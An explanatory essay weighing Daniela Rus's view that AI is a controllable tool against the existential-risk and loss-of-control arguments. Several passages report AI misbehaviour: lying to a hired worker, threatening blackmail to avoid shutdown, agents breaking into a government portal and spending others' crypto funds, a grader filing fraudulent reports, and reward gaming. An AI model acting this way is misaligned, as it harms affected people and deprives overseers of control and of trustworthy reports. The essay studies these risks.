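# Daniela Rus on whether advanced AI threatens humanity

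## Who Daniela Rus is and what the existential-risk argument says

Daniela Rus is a Romanian-American roboticist who directs the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). For about a decade she has told general audiences that machines will not take over the world, and that the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) depend on how people choose to use it. Several of the field's best-known researchers disagree and see a real chance that advanced AI will kill everyone or leave people permanently unable to control their own future.

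Rus has written a great deal about robots and jobs but only a few lines about AI takeover, most of them in talks and articles about something else. Her position on existential risk is therefore partly an inference, and it helps to separate what she has said from what her words seem to imply.

### Her work

Rus, a native of Cluj-Napoca, came to the United States with her family and earned her doctorate at Cornell with a thesis on how robots can plan fine movements. According to an interviewer for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, her algorithms were too advanced for the robotic hands of the day, which led her to work on the bodies and brains of machines together ever since. She moved from Dartmouth College to MIT in 2004 and became director of CSAIL, MIT's largest research laboratory, in 2012. Rus (2023), in *The future of AI innovation and the role of academics*, put the laboratory's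 membership at more than 1,500.

In July 2026 she received the High-Tech Prize of the Bavarian Minister-President. The selection committee, as Gordon and Shipps (2026), in *Daniela Rus receives Bavarian Minister-President's High-Tech Prize*, report, cited her work on self-organizing groups of robots, soft robotics, autonomous vehicles and brain-inspired AI. Some of the machines are odd. Her group built small boats that assemble themselves into bridges, and helped build a folded robot, made of sausage casing, that a patient swallows inside a capsule of ice and a surgeon then steers with a magnet. (Hospitals do not use it yet.)

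Her best-known contribution to AI proper is the liquid network, a small neural network that can keep adapting after training. It was inspired by *C. elegans*, a millimeter-long worm with 302 neurons. An ordinary artificial neuron uses simple arithmetic to turn incoming numbers into an output, whereas a liquid neuron follows a differential equation whose time constant, roughly how fast the neuron responds, changes with the input. The wiring also contains loops, so earlier inputs affect how the network handles later ones. Rus's favorite comparison is that a conventional network needs about 100,000 artificial neurons to learn to steer and accelerate a car, while a liquid network needs 19. She gave it in *The Future of AI and Us with Daniela Rus*, an interview for the American public-television science series NOVA. Gordon and Shipps call these 19 "control neurons", so the figure is best read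 as the size of the part that does the steering.

Rus has co-founded several companies. The World Economic Forum's *Daniela Rus* lists Liquid AI, which builds small models that run on phones and in cars; Venti Technologies, which automates trucks in ports; and Themis AI, which works on estimating how uncertain a model is. She also co-founded The Routing Company, which develops on-demand shared transit.

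Rus published two books for general readers with the science writer Gregory Mone in 2024, *The Heart and the Chip*, about robots, and *The Mind's Mirror*, about the risks and rewards of AI. In *Robots aren't magic, but they could give humans 'superpowers'*, an excerpt from the first, she writes that robots are still primitive compared with people and that working on them has only increased her admiration for the human mind and body. When the *Communications of the ACM* interviewer asked how she would answer people who find her visions somewhat utopian, she replied that she was setting ambitious goals, not presenting an ideal, and that the ethical and social problems needed attention along with the technical ones.

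### The argument she is up against

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The argument that AI poses such a risk concerns a particular kind of system, which Rus's own terms help explain.

In *Remarks about AI* (September 2017), Rus distinguishes narrow AI from general AI. Narrow AI does one kind of task. Her example is AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. She points out that the program could not handle a larger board or play chess. General AI matches or exceeds people across a broad range of cognitive tasks, and Rus says this is the kind "everyone is worried about."

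That is nearly right. Most of the worry attaches to a further stage, superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rus's definition of general AI covers both stages, since she includes systems "more advanced" than a human, but the argument for existential risk treats them separately because the first may lead to the second. The Oxford-trained reader of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* will know a longer version. A compact one appears in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), a commentary that accepts much of the reasoning but thinks other harms more urgent. In outline:

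1. AI may come to exceed people at most tasks. Once a system is as good as human researchers, its developers can set it to work on improving AI, and each improved version can speed up the next. The computer scientist I. J. Good described this "intelligence explosion" in 1965. An explosion is not strictly necessary, since slow progress would also get there eventually.

2. Its goals may differ from ours. Developers specify what they want through instructions and rewards, and they can leave out something they care about. The result is a misspecified objective. In one experiment, developers rewarded an agent in a computer race for collecting points, on the assumption that it would try to win. It went round in circles collecting points. Nothing here requires malice or consciousness.

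3. It may gain the means to act on those goals and to resist correction. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and very hard to reach once someone has switched the system off. In Bostrom's thought experiment, a superintelligent system with the goal of making paper clips takes resources from everything else, and then treats the people who try to stop it as an obstacle. This is loss of control: AI systems act against human wishes, and people can no longer correct or stop them.

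4. The result could be irreversible. Engineers usually make a technology safe by letting it fail, finding out why, and fixing it. That method breaks down if the system that fails is also able to prevent the repair.

People often struggle to accept the third step because it seems to require someone foolish enough to give an AI weapons. A speaker in the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos* replied that nobody gave humanity its guns either. He argued that if 10,000 people were put naked on the savanna, their descendants would eventually build nuclear weapons. On this view, the danger lies in automating the general ability to work out how to get what one lacks.

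The second step has the most direct evidence, though on a small scale. Brookings describes a test in which researchers told GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to get past a website's check for human visitors by hiring a person. The model pretended to have impaired vision, and the worker it hired believed it. The AI company Anthropic disclosed that in some tests its Claude models threatened to reveal a researcher's affair if he shut them down. These cases establish that a system can pursue a task by means its developers did not want, but not that it could succeed against determined opposition, which is the third step.

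The conclusion needs all four steps, so its probability is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. For illustration, someone who gives each step a 60% chance ends up at about 13%, while someone who gives each a one-in-three chance ends up at about 1%. Two people can therefore disagree only moderately about each step, yet one is alarmed and the other isn't. A critic need only show that one step fails, provided it fails permanently. An argument that general AI is a long way off delays the first step and doesn't address the other three.

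Catastrophe through misuse is a separate risk from loss of control. Misuse is harm that people cause deliberately with AI, such as automated fraud or, at the extreme, a weapon capable of mass killing. The system does what its user wants, whereas in a loss of control it does something nobody wants, even if everyone involved meant well. The remedies also differ, because laws and restrictions on access can help against criminals but do not fix a misspecified objective. Rus's frequent remarks about what she calls "supervillains" concern misuse.

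Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, all take the four-step argument seriously. Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, puts the odds of human extinction at 10% to 20%, according to Fortune (2026). Bengio, another pioneer of the field, has focused on the third step, and Brookings quotes him calling a system's adoption of survival as a subgoal "the most dangerous scenario." Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, and Tegmark, an MIT physicist, warned with Stephen Hawking in 2014 that the long-term impact of AI depends on whether anyone can control it at all.

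In *Rise of the robots*, Rus (2018) approvingly quotes Tegmark's line that asking whether people are for or against AI is like asking whether our ancestors were for or against fire. Both think the technology is coming and that what matters is handling it well, but they disagree about what could go wrong.

### What Rus has said about takeover

Rus has rejected the idea of a machine takeover outright at least three times. In the 2017 remarks, she argued that AI is not the beginning of "SkyNet, the Singularity, or the end of the world," and said she did not believe machines would take over. In a 2018 article for the Financial Times, she called fears of an AI apocalypse "hugely inflated." Her latest and bluntest rejection is in *The Heart and the Chip*, where she writes that when people learn what she does, some ask when the robots are taking over the world and others ask when their car will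 drive them to work. Sam Kean, who reviewed the book in The American Scholar's *Thought Experimenter*, quotes her reply, "Never, and not for a long time, respectively."

The reasons Rus gave in 2017 and 2018 were about the limits of AI at the time, such as its lack of creativity and social intelligence. Those limits are better evidence that AI does not yet threaten humanity than that it never will, and she has granted that they will probably be overcome. Malone, Rus and Laubacher (2020) open *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* by asking whether superintelligent computers will someday take over the world. They answer mainly with a forecast that human-level AI is very likely to arrive someday, but probably many decades from now. If they are right, the claim that AI will never threaten humanity needs a further reason why machines that capable would stay under human control. The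 closest her work comes to giving one is the claim that AI is a tool.

Rus rejects the fear of machines like Skynet and the Terminator, which turn on their makers in films, and in the 2024 excerpt she dismisses the science-fiction idea that intelligent machines will "inevitably revolt." Hinton and Bengio do not hold that revolt is inevitable, and the danger from a misspecified objective does not involve revolt. Her words clearly count against the popular fear, but it is less clear how far they count against the researchers' version.

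Rus's 2023 article in the Boston Globe is weak evidence that she worries about AI threatening humanity. It ends by warning that people may be unable to fully control the technologies they have invented unless universities get a large shared computing facility. But the problems she lists in the article are biased data, inequality, privacy and the difficulty of seeing how large language models work, and she was writing to win research funding.

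In July 2025 Rus and Hinton appeared on programs in Geneva a day apart. Mishra (2025) reported that the United Nations held its AI for Good summit there that week. Hinton compared present AI systems to a cute tiger cub, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). In a talk transcribed in Digital Watch's *The State of the model* (2025), Rus said she was very optimistic, provided that technologists, business leaders and policymakers came up with the right frameworks.

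Her main public statements on AI and its dangers are these:

| Date | Statement | Occasion and subject |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | *Remarks about AI* | Prepared remarks on the uses of AI and robots, and on jobs |
| March 2018 | *Rise of the robots* | Financial Times article on robots and work |
| December 2020 | Malone and colleagues | MIT research brief on AI and employment |
| July 2023 | *The future of AI innovation* | Boston Globe article asking for a university research cloud |
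| 2024 | *The Heart and the Chip* | Book with Gregory Mone on robots |
| 2024 | *The Mind's Mirror* | Book with Gregory Mone on the risks and rewards of AI |
| 10 July 2025 | *The State of the model* | Talk in Geneva on frontier AI and its governance |
| 29 July 2026 | NOVA | Broadcast interview on liquid networks, vehicles and robots |

Rus does not seem to have given a probability in these statements or elsewhere. Many of her peers have. They call the number p(doom), a best guess at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine it and that people disagree on what counts as doom. Some mean only extinction. Estimates vary enormously. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* includes 2023 estimates of 70% from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and more than 80% from Dan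 Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. That page accompanies a book about the danger, so its selection probably leans high. Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, told Fortune only that her figure is "not zero."

These numbers became widely debated in public in September 2026, after a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Rus's NOVA interview had aired some weeks earlier. The host asked her directly whether the steady progress of robots and AI held dangers for people, and she spoke of tools, supervillains and guardrails but did not mention takeover. Her "never" was a quick answer to a question she hears from strangers, so she may not have meant it as an estimate, though it could be read as a probability of zero.

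## Her claim that AI is a tool under human control

Rus has been calling AI a tool since at least 2017, and her wording has hardly changed. In remarks that year, she told people who make nervous jokes about Skynet that "AI is just a tool," a very powerful one, and no more good or bad in itself than other tools. "It is what we choose to do with it," she added. In *The Heart and the Chip*, Rus and Mone make the same point about robots, writing that a hammer isn't inherently good or bad either and that readers should think of the new machines as "very advanced hammers." When the NOVA host asked her about dangers in July 2026, she began her answer with "Think of robots and AI as tools."

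AI has changed more since 2017 than Rus's wording of her claim has. Her example then was AlphaGo, which could only play Go. On NOVA she also described AI agents, which take actions to complete multi-step tasks as well as answering questions. She explained that an agent asked how to build a car launches a set of software assistants that search the internet and return a whole project, including the costs and the physics. Unlike the hammer to which she compares AI, such an agent doesn't need a person to direct every action. Rus knows this, and her book mentions that robots "accomplish tasks independently." She probably chose the hammer to calm readers frightened by films, so it would be unfair to treat it as a theory of how machines behave. But she gives no fuller account of why very capable machines would stay under control.

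### What "tool" can mean

Depending on the sentence, Rus's claim can mean any of three things:

- AI is morally neutral, and its value depends on what people use it for.
- AI does what its users choose.
- People ought to keep AI under their direction.

Rus clearly holds that AI is neutral and thinks people ought to direct it. *Exploring the societal impacts of AI* (Daniel, 2026) reports that she said at an MIT forum in 2026 that the role of "the human as the decider" remains very important at work. MIT News quotes her on the need to create machines that are "friendly to people." Both remarks are about how things should go.

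She is less clear about whether AI does what its users choose. The statement in the 2024 book that "What happens with robots and AI is up to us" seems to require that it does, because if AI sometimes does things that nobody chose, its effects depend on more than our choices. Yet she often talks about machines going wrong. In the Quanta Magazine podcast *Are Robots About to Level Up?* (2024), she points out that a vision system with 92% accuracy still makes mistakes 8% of the time. She also tells a story from her student days at Cornell, when she and her friends spent a night programming an industrial arm to cut a professor's birthday cake. They wrote the software for a soft, round sponge cake, but someone brought a hard, square ice cream cake. The arm flailed and nearly destroyed the cake before the professor calmly pressed the red stop button.

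Read charitably, Rus's claim is that AI does what people choose if engineers have built it properly, and that someone can turn it off if they haven't.

The argument for existential risk is compatible with AI being neutral. Bostrom's imaginary system is dangerous even though making paper clips isn't wicked and its user need not have bad intentions. People who fear loss of control also agree that humans ought to direct AI, and if anything, they insist on this more than Rus does. But they doubt that a sufficiently capable system will do what its users choose, or that the button will still work.

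### Russell's objection

In her 2025 talk in Geneva, transcribed by Digital Watch, Rus reminded the audience of Mickey Mouse summoning a broomstick in *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* and said that with AI you no longer need magic for that. The example fits poorly with her claim that AI is a tool under human control. The apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water for him but doesn't know how to make it stop, so it keeps following his order and floods the place. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of methods for training AI through rewards, gives the same cartoon as a classic example of a misspecified objective.

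Stuart Russell generalizes this story into an objection to how the field builds AI. Under what he calls the standard model, developers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine looks for the actions that best achieve it. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that the result could be catastrophic if this approach ever produces machines of human or greater intelligence.

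Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that objectives are hard to write down outside games. In chess, the rules define winning, so a fixed objective works well. In other settings, people care about many things at once and mention only a few of them. Russell therefore expects the standard model to become less and less workable in real applications.

The next step in the argument is that a machine has no reason to protect what its objective leaves out, and may use it up. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, the modern equivalent is an AI that is told to prevent climate change and does so by eliminating humans, who cause it.

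Greater capability makes a bad objective more dangerous. A weak machine gets stuck early, like the arm with the cake, but a strong one finds routes its developers never thought of. Like Bostrom's paper-clip maker, it also has a reason to stop people from interfering. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) quotes Russell's line that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The resulting harm occurs without anyone choosing it and without the machine malfunctioning.

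Rus mostly talks about machines that are given the right task and fail at it, whereas Russell worries about machines that successfully carry out the wrong task. Better engineering in the ordinary sense reduces the failures Rus describes but can make the problem that worries Russell worse.

His remedy is to leave the machine unsure of what people want. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem* (2020) gives his three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behavior is its ultimate source of information about them. An invented example shows why the uncertainty helps. Suppose a robot's plan has an 80% chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 20% chance of losing her 20. If the robot goes ahead, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it waits, and she switches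 it off whenever the plan is bad, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. A robot whose only objective is her benefit therefore does better by letting her switch it off.

Waiting has no advantage if the robot is certain that the plan is good. If it also expects her to press the switch by mistake now and then, waiting is worse than going ahead. According to the 2025 paper, a robot has less incentive to defer when it is too certain and knows the human to be irrational.

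This is close to a method for making AI a tool in Rus's sense. Russell thinks developers have to design AI to be that kind of tool, and that the standard model leaves this out.

### The humanoid and the watering can

One of Rus's own stories is a good example of a misspecified objective. She told NOVA about meeting a humanoid robot in a small demonstration area with a fake plant and a watering can. She asked what it could do, and it replied that it helped humans in the home. When she asked it to water the plant, it did so slowly and well, then turned back to her. "Now, can you water my friend over here?" she said. The robot reached for the can and was ready to pour water on her friend's shoes.

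In one way the robot was an ideal tool, because when she said "water" it went for the water. But it followed only her words and missed what any person would also have understood from them. Russell's first step relies on this gap between instruction and intention. The request was a trap, however, and a human helper might have done the same thing as a joke.

If anything, the story supports Rus's view that today's robots are limited, and it is not evidence of a coming takeover. The robot had no apparent aim beyond the latest instruction, it did not resist anyone, and the friend could step back.

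Rus concludes that humanoids need common sense. That would surely prevent the mistake with the shoes, but it isn't clear that it would answer Russell's objection, because knowing what people want is different from acting on it. A much more capable humanoid would know that people dislike wet shoes, but whether it kept the shoes dry would depend on what its training had rewarded.

Her laboratory has also worked on a safeguard that doesn't depend on common sense. In the 2024 Quanta Magazine podcast, she describes "barrier net," a final layer that can be added to any kind of model to force its output into a safe region that depends on the task. She grants that this doesn't explain how the network reached its decision, but it guarantees that the decision meets the safety specification, even if the objective was wrong. That guarantee is useful, and for a car or a robot arm it may be most of what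 one needs. But somebody still has to specify the safe region. An engineer could rule out tipping the can over a person and forget about the electrical socket. For an agent acting freely on the internet, the list of things to rule out is very long.

### AI agents in 2026

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving. In the Fortune article *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Forlini (2026) explains that all of them are examples of misalignment, in which a model fails to follow instructions or does something its developer did not authorize and would not have wanted. Misalignment is more or less the opposite of AI doing what its users choose.

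In one case, a "highly persistent" internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused it access. In another, a model made a payment from somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet to finish a test task. The first model's written reasoning repeatedly included the question of whether its actions were "ethical," and the second's considered permission before concluding that the funds were "effectively abandoned," but both models went ahead. Their failure therefore differed from the humanoid's lack of common sense. Written reasoning may not faithfully record what drives a model, but it at least shows that the relevant consideration was available to it.

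Bengio's explanation of a related OpenAI incident, which Forlini quotes, is close to Russell's objection. OpenAI wanted honest solutions, but when an automated scoring program misses a successful cheat, it rewards the cheat too, and "such cheats become more likely next time."

The case with the largest political consequences involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a government statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records. According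 to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable."

A defender of the tool view could reasonably reply that people built these agents and decided where to run them. OpenAI ran the Medicare agent without the usual safeguards of public models. It has since cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, tightened its security, improved its grading and extended its monitoring. As far as the published accounts show, no model obstructed these changes. On this view, the incidents were failures of engineering and management, and OpenAI responded to them as people respond to faults in any machine.

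Rus's claim seems right as an account of who is responsible. Australia's government is taking a similar line. It has accepted a recommendation to consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's model engages in harmful conduct that the company did not take reasonable steps to prevent. But lawmakers would have little use for such an offence if AI only ever did what somebody chose.

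The reply works less well as reassurance. An explosion at a chemical plant is also an engineering failure, and Russell could readily describe loss of control as one. The harm depends on whether people find and fix the fault in time. Here they did, because the damage was small enough to wait until September. But they had to search billions of records to learn what the AI had done in June, which nobody has to do with a tool like a hammer. OpenAI also relies partly on AI models to grade other models, and in the most recent of the 19 cases, on 6 October, one of those graders tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

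It is also unclear who "we" are when Rus says that the outcome is up to us. The Australian officials who run the portal made no choice about the agent and did not know it existed.

None of the cases Forlini describes involves a system that people could not stop. The cases are strong evidence against the idea that AI agents do what their users choose, but much weaker evidence against the idea that people can still restrict them. Rus's optimism depends only on people being able to restrict the agents, and on this remaining true as the systems improve.

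### Her own remarks about control

Two of Rus's statements fit awkwardly with her claim that AI is a tool under human control. One is the closing warning of her 2023 Boston Globe article, which imagines a future where "we cannot fully control" our own inventions. She was arguing for more university computing power, because companies were racing to deploy "black-box" language models while academics lacked the means to find out how they work. If control depends on understanding, and the understanding is still missing, then calling AI a tool doesn't establish that anyone controls it. The article never mentions extinction, though, and a lack of full control can be far less serious than that, as when a lender cannot explain why its software turns down loans.

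In the Geneva talk, Rus named "loss of human agency" as a long-term risk, alongside effects on the climate. She did not define it and moved straight on to how to manage risk. She proposed, in part, building systems "aligned with human values." People who worry about loss of control use similar language, and it is not a requirement anyone places on ordinary tools such as hammers.

Loss of agency could equally refer to machines that people can no longer correct or to people who stop deciding things for themselves. Her other writing gives the second reading some support. In a passage on overreliance, *An Excerpt from The Mind's Mirror*, by Rus and Mone, describes a taxi driver whose navigation app kept sending him toward a blocked street. They had circled the same area three times before Rus suggested that he look up and take the longer way round. But she says that overreliance is not a problem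 on the scale of ethics or bias, so it would be an odd choice for one of the two long-term risks on her list. She had also named "erosion of expertise" as a medium-term risk, so by loss of agency she presumably meant something more than fading skills.

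## Her claim that human-level AI is far off and would give warning

If general AI is many decades away, people have many decades to learn how to control it, and it matters much less for now whether Rus's tool claim would hold for such a system. She has called general AI far off since 2017, though her later forecasts are vaguer than the early ones:

| Date | Forecast | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | Experts agree that it is decades before anyone has to worry | Nobody knows how to get from narrow AI to general AI |
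| December 2020 | "At least many decades away," though very likely someday | Earlier predictions kept failing, and AI still reasoned poorly |
| 2024, *The Heart and the Chip* | "A distant possibility" | A program that plays chess like a grandmaster can't steer a car |
| August 2024, Quanta podcast | "A long time" before robots can do everything people do | None given |
| July 2026, NOVA | No date | The design behind chatbots has a ceiling |

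The 2026 entry concerns only one method and leaves open that another could reach human-level AI soon. Her book on AI, *The Mind's Mirror*, would be a natural place to give a date for that. In an excerpt, Fast Company Middle East's *How to know if AI will steal your job*, Rus and Mone mention that some experts think AI may threaten "our dominance as a species." They neither endorse nor dispute this before turning to jobs, which Rus suspects are a large source of the public's fear. "Will AI Steal Your Job?" is the book's longest chapter, according to Kirkus Reviews' *The Mind's Mirror*.

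### The argument from failed predictions

In 2017, Rus's reason was that nobody knew how to get to general AI. That was a fair description of the field, but it is weak evidence that general AI was far off. That same year, researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots. Three years later, Malone and colleagues described GPT-3, a language model built on that design, as a "step toward AGI."

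Malone and colleagues still expected a long wait, and their argument for it is the most careful in any of Rus's work. They cite a 2015 review of predictions made since the field began, which found that experts and nonexperts alike predicted, on average, that human-level AI was about 20 years away. In their words, "human-level AI has seemed 20 years away for the last 60 years." They grant that the prediction could be right this time but think that very unlikely.

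Forecasters continue to predict that AGI is close. When Elon Musk was asked in May 2024 how long it would take to reach AGI, he replied "Next year." By late 2025 he was saying it might come as soon as 2026, as Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Predicts AGI by 2026* (2025) reports.

This record of failed predictions is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but a weaker reason to expect a long wait. Laplace's rule of succession is a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. After 60 years without success, it gives a 61/81 chance of another 20 years without success, leaving about a 25% chance that human-level AI arrives in that time. The rule ignores everything known about AI, so the figure deserves little weight, but a 25% chance isn't "very unlikely." To conclude that human-level AI is "many decades" away, Malone and colleagues also need their other premise, that the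 AI of 2020 lacked something important and hard to supply.

### The ceiling

Rus now relies mostly on that other premise. She told NOVA that a transformer passes information in one direction, from input to output, and that training repeats this until the model has memorized what its developers put in. The model then generates answers by statistical methods. Holding more knowledge therefore requires a bigger model, and nothing in the design represents physics or the constraints of the real world. She believes this limits how much such models can achieve, and says the latest data look like an S-curve, with progress continuing but more slowly than a year or two before.

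She has held this view since at least 2024, when she told Communications of the ACM that without new ideas, results would become "increasingly incremental." In Geneva in 2025, she said that pure scaling was starting to show diminishing returns.

Her best illustration of the missing physics is a video of someone pulling a carry-on suitcase up a hill, which doesn't show how hard the person is pulling or how that effort differs on a smooth floor. A robot that learns only from video never gets this information. Her group therefore records the muscle activity, gaze, pose and touch of people working in a kitchen, and trains robots on the data.

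The argument is convincing about robots but less so about AI in general. Developers make transformers bigger, but they also train them by trial and error, the method Rus described to NOVA with the example of a car learning to drive round a racetrack. This training requires a way to recognize a good answer, but nobody has to know the answer beforehand, so a model can find solutions that weren't in its training text. The models could therefore keep getting much better even if, as she says, returns from size alone are diminishing.

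She also doesn't say how high the ceiling is. It could be well below human ability at household work and well above it at mathematics or programming. (Her company Liquid AI sells an alternative to large transformers, so she has both unusual expertise here and a commercial interest.)

Rus is impressed by what these models can do. In Automated's *Daniela Rus on Humanoid Robots, Physical AI, and the Future of Robotics* (2026), she recalls a March 2023 talk at MIT that showed GPT-4's "absolutely stunning" abilities in programming, language and reasoning, and she calls the latest AI agents "unbelievable."

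### How her claims have held up

Rus's claims have held up worst in mathematics. In 2017 she said that AI could not put together "unfamiliar combinations of ideas" and that such limits would keep it from outthinking humanity. She repeated this in 2018, and the 2020 brief softened it to "usually can't."

FrontierMath is a benchmark of hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. The best score on Tier 4, its hardest part, was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI (September 2026) in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

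Benchmark problems have known answers, but AI systems have also solved open problems. In early November 2026, a startup's research system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people it is named after, reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that human experts have since gone through the proof and understood it. A month later, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, as GeekRadar (December 2026) describes in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. Nobody had written these proofs before, so the systems can't have memorized them. The results seem to refute the claim that AI cannot combine ideas in new ways, at least in mathematics.

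Rus and Mone made a stronger claim in 2024, writing that great poems, and equations that reduce a law of nature to a few variables, "will remain the work of people." This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 brief, in which Rus and her co-authors said they did not believe any categorical statement they knew of about what computers will never do. The newer claim may still be partly right. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal accept that AI can now solve major problems, but say that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding.

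The evidence on physics is more mixed. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. That result is hard to reconcile with Rus's claim, in her January 2025 article *To Interact With the Real World, AI Will Gain Physical Intelligence*, that current models have "no grasp of physics." But the model also failed in 39% of episodes in a simulation, where failures can't hurt anyone.

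Real humanoids do best in the settings where Rus would expect them to. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that one picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. Rus had told Automated in May that a constrained factory differs from a place full of people, and that humanoids are "not ready for prime time." She called it an extraordinary feat when humanoids outran people in a Chinese half marathon, but pointed out that the course was smooth and free of obstacles, so the robots mostly had to repeat one movement.

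The best support for her view comes from office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own research, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any of them. Graded against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. So a milder version of what Rus said in 2017 is still true nine years later.

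The two kinds of evidence are consistent if AI is strongest where a computer can check the answer and weaker where someone has to judge what is worth doing. Such a system would fall short of general AI, but it could still be very good at large parts of AI research, much of which consists of raising a measurable score.

Rus has also overestimated how quickly AI would progress. In 2017 she said that self-driving technology would significantly reduce road deaths "before the end of the decade." In May 2026 she said that self-driving vehicles still had a long way to go, and that people can't hail a driverless Waymo in Boston because sensors work badly in snow and rain and the driving is too chaotic. In a January 2025 article, she wrote that AI would finally move into the physical world that year, but eighteen months later she told NOVA that it still worked primarily inside computers. But she correctly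 predicted in 2018 that systems would soon read and synthesize entire libraries.

Her mistaken forecasts have generally overestimated machines in the physical world and underestimated them in the digital one. *The Mind's Mirror* cites Amara's law, which holds that people tend to overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. Her own forecasts about cars and creativity are decent examples.

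Her wrong predictions about digital tasks matter more for existential risk. Her 2017 definition of general AI concerns "cognitive tasks," and a system can improve its successor, break into a computer or deceive its overseers without hands. Weak robots offer some protection, because an AI that can't maintain its own power plants and chip factories needs people to do it. That could make a permanent takeover harder, unless the AI builds better robots or gets enough people to cooperate through persuasion, payment or deception.

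### Timing and safety are different disagreements

At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years." At the same event, Hinton said that superintelligence is closer than expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. Forbes Australia (November 2026) reports both remarks in *'Sock puppets'*.

Each of them claims both that very capable AI will come soon, which contradicts the forecasts of 2017 and 2020, and that it would be dangerous if it came. Christiano worries, much as Bengio does, that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. If that is right, the same would be true of a system that developers trained in the same way in 2060.

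According to Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview from February, Russell thinks AGI is still several major breakthroughs away and that the industry has used scale to hide the limits of its methods. This is close to Rus's view of those limits, but Russell's objection to fixed objectives does not depend on when AGI arrives.

Like Rus, the AI researcher Andrew Ng thinks AGI is far off. He said in February 2026 that it is decades away, as PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* reports. But Ng means AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, including learning to drive. A system could fall well short of that standard and still be able to do enormous damage, so Ng could be right about AGI even if Christiano is right about takeover.

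The best reason to find Rus's forecast reassuring is probably that researchers could use the extra time to make AI safer, by finding better ways to train it and check the results. But this depends on people doing that work before they need it, and they have less reason to do it if they think the danger is decades off.

### Benchmarks and brakes

In 2017, Rus answered people who thought her forecast might be wrong by proposing "concrete benchmarks that tell us when we actually need to worry." She said that the worst case could not happen overnight and that people who knew the warning signs could "hit the brakes before any trouble occurs."

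The proposal was sensible, and AI companies now have policies of roughly this kind, but she named no benchmarks. The obvious candidates are the abilities she was reassured to find AI lacked, such as creative intelligence and combining ideas in unfamiliar ways. If those are the benchmarks, AI met one of them in 2026 through its work in mathematics.

The proposal works only if somebody notices the sign and the people in charge then stop for long enough to make a difference. Rus has expressed doubts about parts of this. In the same 2017 remarks she said that "we can't stop technology from improving," though she may have meant that people can halt a dangerous project without halting progress in general. In Geneva in 2025 she said that AI's risks, unlike the pandemic, are known in advance, which gives researchers a chance to respond with foresight. But she also said, according to Digital Watch's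 transcript, that AI "outstrips our ability to build effective governance."

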